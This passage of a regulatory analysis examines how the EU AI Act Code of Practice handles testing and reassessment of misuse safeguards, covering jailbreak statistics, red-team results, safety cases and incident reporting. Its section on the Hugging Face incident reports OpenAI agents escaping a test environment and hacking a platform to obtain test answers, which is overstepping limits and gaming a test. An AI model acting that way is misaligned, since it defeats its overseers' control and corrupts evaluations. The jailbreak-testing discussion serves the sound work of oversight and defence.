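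Appendix 3.3 deals with the safeguards themselves. The more a provider's acceptance decision depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard, including with jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A provider whose model knows little about pathogens can test its biological classifier lightly. If the model would be dangerous without the classifier, nearly the whole case for release depends on it, and light testing won't do. The provider must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and take into account:

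- how far the safeguards work as planned;
- how far people have circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, or can do so now;
- how likely their effectiveness is to change in the future.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need expertise in both testing and the risk itself. A doctorate, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work can indicate this expertise. Teams also need enough computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. At eight hours a day, that is 160 hours per tester, which must cover designing the tests, running them and analysing the results. Under METR's template, testers should spend thousands of hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak. Completing even 2,000 hours in 20 business days would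 take 13 full-time testers.

Testers with access to a version of the model with few safeguards can measure how dangerous it would be if the safeguards failed. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the models' cyber safeguards and tested whether the models could break into a well-protected simulated company network by themselves. It warned that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. A provider needs to test the model both with and without safeguards, because Measure 7.3 requires its Model Report to compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

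### Who counts as an independent evaluator

Before release, Appendix 3.5 requires adequately qualified independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. The provider may do without them if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, or if the provider searched for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. A separate duty covers external evaluators' access to the model after release.

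The external evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and proper information security. The provider must give them adequate access, time and information, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. Without that last rule, a provider could watch the attacks and block only those, leaving the underlying weakness in place. Appendix 3.5 refers to evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which should include tests of safeguards, but it doesn't expressly require external evaluators to attack the safeguards in addition to measuring the model's capabilities.

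The Glossary defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and is free from the provider's control in reaching conclusions. The word "dependence" allows for paid work. A firm that earns 5% of its income from a provider is probably independent, and one that earns 80% is probably not, but the Code sets no threshold.

At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, participants gave positive feedback but also raised concerns. They asked for clarifications to the scoring system and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office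 says its position is its current view and may change. A settled scoring system would make it harder for a provider to claim that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

Independent evaluators are hard to find because the field is small. SecureBio helped build the benchmark behind xAI's former one-in-twenty limit, and it also works for the regulator. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations, as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI that also includes GovAI. Much of the evidence and several of the proposals below come from these three organisations. The Office may also evaluate models itself under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act.

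### What 300 failed attacks prove

Imagine that testers make 300 attempts to jailbreak a chatbot and none of them gets a harmful answer. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

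If about 300 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts quickly gives nearly the same upper bound, so 3,000 failed attempts with no successes would lower it to 0.1%.

When no attack succeeds, the usual textbook margin of error comes out as zero, which wrongly implies that the safeguard is perfect. The Wilson interval remains valid when success rates are close to zero. For 300 attempts with no successes, it gives an upper limit of about 1.3% on the success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak tests, applies it to 5,000 runs, made up of 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each.

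Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true in jailbreak tests. Testers often try a few methods on many questions each. If the 300 attempts consist of ten methods tried on 30 questions each, and a method tends to work on every question or on none, the testers have in effect made only ten attempts. The upper bound is then 26%.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes the same problem in a test for false refusals. Its screening tool for genetic designs refused none of 288 harmless plans. If the plans were independent, the upper bound on the false refusal rate would be about 1%. But they came from only three templates, and counting templates instead of plans raises that bound to 63%.

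Even a true success rate of 1% may be far too high, because successes add up over repeated attempts. The same problem applied to xAI's former limit of one in twenty. If 1,000 people each made 100 attempts, the rate would have to be below 1 in 100,000 for the provider to expect fewer than one success. To establish that with 95% confidence, its testers would need to make about 300,000 independent attempts without a success.

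### When the attacker learns

More attempts don't solve the problem, because real attackers drop methods that fail and vary those that nearly work, rather than choosing at random. If one method in 300 always succeeds, a tester who picks methods at random will succeed once in 300 tries on average. An attacker who finds that method will succeed every time, and so will anyone they share it with.

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests of July 2026 show how much the choice of attacks matters. Timm and colleagues put together 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreaking techniques, and had one experienced red-teamer choose another 500 combinations from the same techniques. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyber-attacks. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's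 were universal jailbreaks. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to a particular model, so a persistent attacker could presumably do better.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how testers count successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent the same unchanged requests to a model several times. The attack appeared to succeed 100% of the time when they checked only for phrases of refusal, 50% when another model judged whether the answers were harmful, and 42% in an informal manual review. Changing the procedure also moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that researchers should therefore report how success varies across an attack's possible settings.

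Measuring the effort an attacker needs is better than measuring an average success rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, does this with survival curves, which doctors use to show what share of patients are still alive after a given time. In the study, the curve shows what share of harmful scenarios remain unbroken after testers have tried a given number of strategies. If the first strategy breaks 10 of 100 scenarios and the second breaks 9 of the remaining 90, the share still unbroken is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A scenario that withstands every strategy counts as unbroken so far, since the next strategy might break it.

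This curve is more useful to a provider than a single rate, because the provider can compare it with the effort the expected attackers are likely to make. It still covers only the strategies the testers thought of.

### From red-team effort to estimated risk

Clymer and colleagues go further by using the effort needed to get past safeguards to estimate risk. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, depends on three claims about an imaginary AI assistant. The first is that the assistant can raise the risk above a set threshold only by helping novices along one specific route to harm. The second is that the added risk will stay below the threshold if the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its own procedures. The third is that the developer will keep the safeguards working.

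The developer estimates the yearly risk with this formula:

yearly risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*T*)

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year and *D* is the damage a successful one would do. *T* is the time a novice will spend before giving up, which varies from person to person, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Experts estimate all of these for a model without safeguards. The red team then measures how much time the safeguards add. If a novice could get a set of answers from the unprotected model in *t* days, and the safeguards add *e* days of jailbreaking, then:

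*p* with safeguards (*t* + *e*) = *p* without safeguards (*t*)

In this model, safeguards reduce risk by slowing every stage of the work, so more people give up before they succeed. The developer also estimates the risk without the assistant and subtracts it to find the risk that the release adds.

In the earlier invented example, twenty people a year seriously try to use a chatbot for a biological attack, and without safeguards each has on average a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing mass casualties. Suppose half of them give up after 30 days and half after 120. The red team finds that the answers a novice would want in the first 30 days take another 90 days to extract.

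| | Novices who give up after 30 days | Novices who give up after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success without safeguards | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |
| Chance of success with safeguards | negligible | 1 in 100,000 |

With safeguards, someone who spends 120 days gets only as far as they would have got in 30 days without them. The yearly risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is just low enough for this provider once it has doubled the estimate as a safety margin. (The example ignores the risk that would exist without AI.)

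If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak, the 90 days shrink to almost nothing and the risk rises back towards 1 in 1,000, but only gradually, because an attack still takes months to prepare. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example figures and found that the risk took three months to cross their threshold, so a developer that could respond within one month would be in time. The argument doesn't work for harm that takes only a few days or a few answers to cause, which probably includes some cyber-attacks. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question.

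The inputs are a bigger weakness. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a biological attack or how long they would persist, and Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, but a capable enough assistant might let a novice do something they could never do alone. The claim that the assistant helps only novices would be false for one that can help an expert develop a new pathogen, so its developer would need a separate argument for experts.

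Even so, a safety case makes it much easier to see what a provider's decision depends on. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail, in its Model Report, why the risk is acceptable, and to give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example, one such condition would be a jailbreak that cuts the extra 90 days to 45. The Code doesn't require a safety case, but a provider that wrote one would have most of what Measure 7.2 requires.

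### How well safeguards held in 2025 and 2026

AISI's testers have broken the safeguards of every system they have tried, but doing so has been taking longer. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a rise from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

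The strength of the safeguards varied greatly even within one model. Davies' team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. More capable models were not much harder to break, as capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort, for example on separate classifiers. This matters for Measure 5.1 because it suggests that a provider with weak safeguards could have built stronger ones.

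The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the same team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Such figures come from specialists with their own automated tools. A novice would need longer, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many days longer from the expert time, and the safety case needs the novice figure. Each tester would have 160 hours in 20 business days, far more than six, so a provider's own team should be able to find weaknesses like these before release.

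FAR.AI's tests give the clearest comparison between companies, because Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four flagship models:

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,000 |
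| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,000 |

The lower bound of $14,000 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The table combines five areas of misuse, so it does not show that xAI's safeguards against biological misuse appear to have improved a good deal between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against the older model but none against the newer one, which did no better in the other four areas and came last overall.

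Finding no success in 1,000 random combinations does not rule out universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, it implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all possible combinations work. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues had people check 600 answers and found that the automated graders rarely raised false alarms (2.3%) but missed 24% of real jailbreaks, and 33% in biology. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The real effect may be smaller, because the graders probably miss borderline answers more often than blatant ones. Even so, a count of zero in biology doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists.

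AISI's automated attack of February 2026 finds universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. It is adaptive, and FAR.AI's testing leaves out adaptive attacks, so AISI's record of breaking every system it has tested is consistent with two models withstanding FAR.AI's attacks.

Developers' own results are harder to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers. Participants look for a single strategy that gets detailed answers to eight target questions, and an answer counts if it scores at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Participants report their own working time. FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak uses 72 requests in each area and a different standard for judging answers, so two companies could both report "no universal jailbreak" and mean different things.

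The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a plan for a group of biological evaluators that it helps to convene, warns that a safeguard evaluation provides evidence only about the configuration tested. Changing the system prompt, the tools or the access can change the result even if the model stays the same. The plan adds that no current type of evaluation directly measures biological risk, because that risk also depends on the attacker and on obstacles outside the model, such as access to materials and a laboratory.

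### No common yardstick

GovAI published two reports in 2026 on how to make such results comparable. In June, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. In October, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that existing requirements, including the Code's, give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Providers therefore use different methods and baselines, and the AI Office has trouble comparing the results.

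The June report recommends that companies measure their safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk. It also recommends that they report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass.

A shared benchmark would let the AI Office see, for example, that one provider's classifier misses ten times as many dangerous requests as another's. But providers may train their safeguards on the benchmark. Similarly, providers quickly block the exact versions of jailbreaks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues rewrote the published ones they used. The Office would need to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly. Even then, a good score would not be a substitute for an open-ended attack by skilled people.

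GovAI also wants companies to report false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguards block. xAI's one-in-twenty limit did not cover these. Suppose one classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones, while another stops 97% and 0.1%. On a service that receives a million harmless biology questions a day, the first blocks 50,000 of them and the second 1,000. Choosing between the classifiers requires knowing both rates and how dangerous the model is.

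SecureBio has built a benchmark, described in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, that tests whether models refuse hazardous biological requests and still answer safe ones. Appendix 3.3 of the Code only requires providers to test how effective their safeguards are, so a provider could comply with it without measuring how often its model refuses safe requests. The Code comes closest to requiring that measurement in Recital (f), which is about preserving beneficial biomedical capabilities.

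GovAI's recommendation to report results for each major deployment would probably make the most difference. A company might offer the same model in a consumer app with strict filters, through a cloud platform with different filters, and to vetted biologists with almost no filters. If it reported only one result for the model, that result would most likely come from the consumer app. The October report found that evaluators pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, like the one for biologists, than to standard deployments, and it lists these programmes first among its five priorities. Since the Model Report must already describe each version, the AI Office has grounds to ask how each one performed.

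The October report also prioritises naming the response that each capability threshold triggers and reporting in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks. The June report sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of result to judge whether a deployment is adequate against a particular type of attacker. These levels would come close to supplying the definition of a misuser that Measure 5.1 lacks. Providers could adopt many of these proposals now, but GovAI notes that some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

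Comparison also depends on companies describing their tests fully. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a checklist for this with advice from 23 experts. A good report states, among other things:

- how many questions the test contained and how the testers graded the answers;
- which version of the model they tested, and which safeguards were active;
- how uncertain the results are and how many times the testers ran the test;
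- what result would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether it fixed this in advance;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

Stating which safeguards were active prevents a common confusion between a model that doesn't know the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge and one that refuses to give them. Both may score badly, but only the first would remain harmless after a jailbreak. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body check any details too sensitive to publish and confirm in the report that it has done so.

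Measure 7.3 of the Code also covers some of this. The Model Report must explain how the provider ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The measure doesn't expressly require a margin of uncertainty for each result, although Appendix 3.1's requirement of rigour suggests that one is needed. STREAM would fill that gap, but it was designed for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and it assesses how well tests are reported, not how well they are done. A version for safeguards would also need to record how many people attacked the model, how skilled they were, how long they spent and what they knew about its defences.

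### Which of Appendix 3.3's questions testers can answer

Testers can largely establish whether safeguards work as planned. They can measure how many known attacks a classifier stops and how many harmless requests it blocks, for each version of the model offered. A plan that relies on several layers failing independently is harder to check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tried to measure whether different defences miss the same attacks, but found that too few attacks succeed against a resistant model to tell. For one safeguard that let through only 1% of attacked prompts, three repeated measurements of its consistency gave −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. A provider with strong safeguards may therefore be unable to show that its second layer would hold if the first failed.

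One working jailbreak proves that people can circumvent the safeguards, but failure to find one shows only that these testers did not succeed with the methods and time they had. That result is still useful if the provider reports it as the minimum effort needed to circumvent the safeguards and compares it with the effort its expected attackers would make. A case for release that treats "no universal jailbreak found" as a finding that none exists doesn't satisfy Appendix 3.3.

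No test can measure the probability that a safeguard will become less effective, because testers cannot sample attacks that nobody has invented. The best available evidence is the provider's own record. If outsiders found six serious jailbreaks in the past year and the provider took five days to fix each one, its safeguards had a known hole for 30 days, or about 8% of the year. That figure is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but it leaves out jailbreaks that their finders kept secret, and a new kind of automated attack could quickly make it obsolete. The provider has to cover the remaining uncertainty with the safety margin that Measure 4.1 requires, and it has very little data for deciding how large that margin should be.

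## When an accepted safeguard must be reassessed

Under the Code, a provider's finding that its safeguards are adequate can lapse. Commitment 5 requires appropriate safeguards throughout the model's lifecycle, and Measure 1.2 requires the provider to keep assessing the risks after release. The provider does this by running quick tests at trigger points set in its Framework, monitoring the model on the market and taking account of serious incidents. If the results undermine its case for release, it must carry out the full assessment again.

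### What would defeat the justification

Under Measure 7.2(2), a provider states in its Model Report the conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable but doesn't require the same of these conditions, so a provider can state them precisely or vaguely. For example, it might write that its justification fails if a universal jailbreak remains unfixed for more than 30 days. If it writes only that the justification fails if its safeguards become much less effective, it can decide afterwards whether that has happened.

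Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring of the model once it is on the market. The Code lists eleven example methods, including bug bounties, watching public forums and known malware, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. The provider must take the list into account but need not use every method. If it has published the model's weights, it can't see the prompts people give to copies they run themselves, so it has to rely much more on public sources.

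The provider must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not using the findings to threaten anyone. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks. This delay can give the provider some time to repair a jailbreak that an evaluator finds, but not one that someone else posts online without warning.

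### A jailbreak published three months after release

The invented chatbot from the previous section has safeguards that only just keep its yearly risk within the provider's limit. Suppose the provider releases it on 1 March, and somebody posts a universal jailbreak for it online on 1 June.

Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". Such grounds exist, for example, when a condition the provider named in advance is met, when the model or its use changes materially, when a serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one, or when developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

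A jailbreak doesn't always meet this test, since the provider may have planned for one and be able to fix it in time. But this chatbot was already at the limit, and the jailbreak removes most of the delay that kept novices from succeeding, so the justification no longer holds.

The provider must then repeat the full assessment, though it can reuse parts that are still appropriate, such as tests of what the model can do without safeguards. Measure 4.2 also covers foreseeable risk, so the provider must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model before a novice has had time to exploit the jailbreak.

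Few of these steps have a fixed deadline:

| What the provider must do | Provision | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the jailbreak | Measure 3.5 | No deadline; monitoring must be "appropriate" |
| Strengthen safeguards or restrict the model | Measure 4.2 | No deadline, but before "proceeding" |
| Repeat the assessment and update the Model Report | Measures 1.2 and 7.6 | A "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds |
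| Send the updated report to the AI Office | Measure 7.7 | Five business days after confirming it |
| Assess the Framework | Measure 1.3 | By the following 1 March; sooner if the jailbreak casts doubt on it |
| Make the regular update to the Model Report | Measure 7.6 | 1 September, if there has been no update since release |

The five business days start when the provider confirms the update, and the Glossary defines confirmation as approval under the provider's own governance procedures. A provider that took four months to reassess and approve could still meet that deadline. Whether four months is "reasonable" should depend on how fast the risk is rising. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, so four would be too long. Even two weeks might be too long for a cyber-attack that takes only days to prepare.

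Measure 7.6 could also delay the repair. When a deliberate change to the model triggers an update to the report, the provider must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. If this rule applied to a patch for the jailbreak, the chatbot would stay vulnerable, or offline, until staff completed the report. The better reading is that the jailbreak triggered the update, so the provider can release the patch first.

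The six-monthly update applies only to a provider's most capable models on the market. An older model no longer needs the update when more capable models replace it, even if millions of people still use it. A provider can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the existing model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

The remaining exception applies to a model whose "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. A provider could argue that a jailbreak changes none of these, since the model was always able to produce the dangerous answers. The AI Office could reply that Appendix 1.3.3 lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". But that heading covers both affordances and other risk sources, and the Code doesn't specify which category the vulnerability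 belongs to.

Measure 1.3 requires the provider to assess its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the Framework is adequate or is being followed. The Code gives a material loss of safeguard effectiveness as an example of such grounds. The provider must consider whether the Framework will suit its models over the next 12 months, record any failures to follow it, and plan how to prevent more. One jailbreak repaired on schedule gives little reason to doubt a Framework. If the Framework assumes repairs within a month and five jailbreaks in a row have each taken three months to repair, the provider should reassess it early.

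### Serious incidents and near misses

Much firmer deadlines apply if someone uses the jailbreak to cause serious harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. Measure 9.3 of the Code requires a signatory to send the AI Office an initial report within:

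- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. They also apply if the signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the harm.

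The initial report covers, among other things, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory must also provide a root cause analysis, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", but can do so later. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. If someone used the June jailbreak to plan an attack that permanently disabled a power station, the signatory would have to report it to the Office within two days. The initial report would normally mention the jailbreak as part of the chain of events, but a full explanation of why the classifier missed it might take months.

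The Glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and they can be grounds for updating the Model Report or assessing the Framework. Near misses do not need a report of their own, but after a serious incident the signatory must report any pattern of near misses that it can reasonably connect to the incident.

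### Is a jailbreak reportable if it causes no harm?

A jailbreak that has caused no harm is almost certainly not a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the Act defines a serious incident as a risk that has materialised, even though it otherwise follows a risk-based approach. When the June jailbreak first appears online, it has only made harm more likely. If a user then obtains instructions for growing a virus but is arrested before starting, that is probably a near miss, which still requires no incident report.

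The jailbreak isn't a "serious cybersecurity breach" in the usual sense either, because the user gets forbidden answers through an ordinary account without breaking into anything. If those answers helped the user hack a company, the five-day deadline could apply.

The AI Office should learn of a serious jailbreak from the updated Model Report, but perhaps only weeks or months later. If the provider decides its justification still holds, it doesn't have to tell the Office about the jailbreak at that point. The Office would then depend on the next regular update, its own questions or public sources.

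Requiring a report on every jailbreak could make important ones harder to notice, since minor ones are common. Requiring reports only on universal jailbreaks for biological or cyber misuse would avoid most of that problem.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities and had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents broke in to get the answers to the test. No user was misusing a model, but whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the same definition that decides whether a provider must report a failed misuse safeguard.

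OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. In a Lawfare analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the incident arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because the hack caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding.

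The Code doesn't fully settle whether signatories must report a cybersecurity breach that causes none of the harms listed in the Act. Measure 9.3 sets a separate five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but under the Glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A signatory could therefore argue that such a breach needs no report. That reading would leave the five-day deadline with very little to cover, so it is more plausible that these breaches must be reported.

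Unreleased models are another gap. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 duties apply once a model is on the market, but OpenAI blamed the hack mainly on a research model it had never released. Commitment 9 covers the "entire model lifecycle", which under Recital (a) includes development before release, so signatories have less excuse than other providers for not reporting such incidents.

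Providers may also fail to notice incidents, or judge them too minor to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent researchers who made the episode public said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on a dormant German wiki. TNW wrote that OpenAI reported this to the Commission, but Euractiv wrote that it had not.

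Arnold and Llerena, writing about similar laws in US states, argue that reporting should depend on how much an event is likely to change the understanding of risk. They would include safety failures that have not yet caused harm, which would cover a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Sharing could matter a great deal for jailbreaks, because a technique that defeats one company's classifier may also defeat another's.

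### Refusal scores that change from day to day

Safeguards can also weaken when a provider changes them. SecureBio found evidence of such changes with BioTIER, its benchmark of 542 biological prompts. Fifteen specialists wrote the prompts, and reviewers approved each one by consensus over three rounds. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone. They should refuse another 149 for the general public but may answer them for verified researchers. The other 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them.

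SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the 398 dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Nearly every model answered almost all the harmless prompts, and none answered fewer than 75%.

The scores also changed from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers were modifying the safeguards around their models. Over three months, refusals of dangerous prompts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because Google had begun blocking requests before the model answered them. The model answered harmless prompts as often as before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous prompts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed.

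Some small daily changes in the score may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But if its answers to different prompts are independent, chance will rarely move its score on 398 prompts by more than seven percentage points between two runs. A lower score shows that the model answers more of the dangerous questions when users simply ask. It doesn't show that the safeguards are easier to break, because BioTIER doesn't yet test resistance to jailbreaks.

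A provider's pre-release judgment applies only to the safeguards it tested. Suppose it tests a chatbot in February and loosens a filter in April because students have complained about refusals. If the looser filter materially undermines the justification for accepting the risk, Measure 7.6 requires a new assessment before the change goes live. Several smaller changes might each seem immaterial but together make the risk unacceptable.

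The provider could catch this by repeating the same test regularly. Measure 1.2 allows providers to schedule quick tests by date, so the provider could run a benchmark like BioTIER every night and begin a full reassessment if refusals fell below a set level. It could also list a fall below that level in the Model Report as one of the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

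## How the AI Office assesses a provider's safeguards

A benchmark like BioTIER can show that a chatbot refuses fewer dangerous questions than before, but not whether the company reassessed the risk before changing its filters. The AI Office can find that out because signatories must send it their reasoning about each model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has also been able to demand more documents, test a model itself, require changes and impose fines.

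### What the Office sees, and when

A signatory gives the Office its full Framework and a Model Report on each model. It may redact the Model Report only where national security laws require this, so the Office sees much more than the public does.

Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the provider to justify in detail its decision to go ahead with the model and to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The provider must also give the safety margin it used and describe how it made the decision, including whether external evaluators influenced it.

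The provider supplies the evidence under Measure 7.3 by describing every safety mitigation, explaining how the mitigations meet Measure 5.1 and setting out their limitations. For a biological classifier, these might include languages in which it performs poorly. The provider also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For the invented chatbot discussed earlier, the risk would be ten times higher without safeguards. Officials have good reason to examine the safeguards closely when the gap is that large, because the risk would far exceed the provider's limit if the safeguards failed.

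The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Officials can use the samples to check the grading, but five are too few to find most errors. If the graders misjudged one answer in 20, five samples would include a misjudged answer less than a quarter of the time, compared with about 95% of the time for 60 samples.

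The Model Report is due by the time the provider places the model on the market, so the Code has no approval step. Measure 7.7 lets the provider delay the report by up to 15 business days if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report on time. The interim report must contain the justification for release, but not the detailed account of the safeguards. During the delay, the Office could have a justification that relies on a classifier but no evidence that the classifier works.

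The deadlines for confirming and sharing a provider's first Framework, which contains its acceptance criteria, can leave the AI Office only about a week to read it before the model is released. Officials then review the Model Report while people are using the model and trying to jailbreak it. If they find the safeguards inadequate, the provider of a chatbot can still add a filter or switch the service off, but a provider cannot recall weights it has published.

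In practice, officials may know a good deal before a model is released. In its July 2025 guidelines on the obligations of general-purpose AI providers, the Commission said it expected close informal cooperation with providers while they train systemic-risk models.

### The powers and their triggers

The enforcement powers in the AI Act apply to signatories and non-signatories alike:

| Article | What the Commission can do | What must be true first |
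|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess whether the provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | The information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the Office is investigating systemic risks; it must consult the AI Board |
| 93 | Request that the provider reduce a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
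| 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider has intentionally or negligently broken the Act, or failed to comply with one of the requests above |

Article 93 also allows the Commission to request measures to comply with the Act. As adopted in 2024, however, the provision refers only to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. The duty to mitigate systemic risk is in Article 55. The Commission therefore needs worrying results from its own evaluation before it can make a provider strengthen a misuse safeguard.

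Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is harsher than requesting a better filter, yet the text doesn't require an evaluation first. The Commission would still have to respect the EU principle of proportionality, and it would struggle to defend a recall with less evidence than it needs to request a filter.

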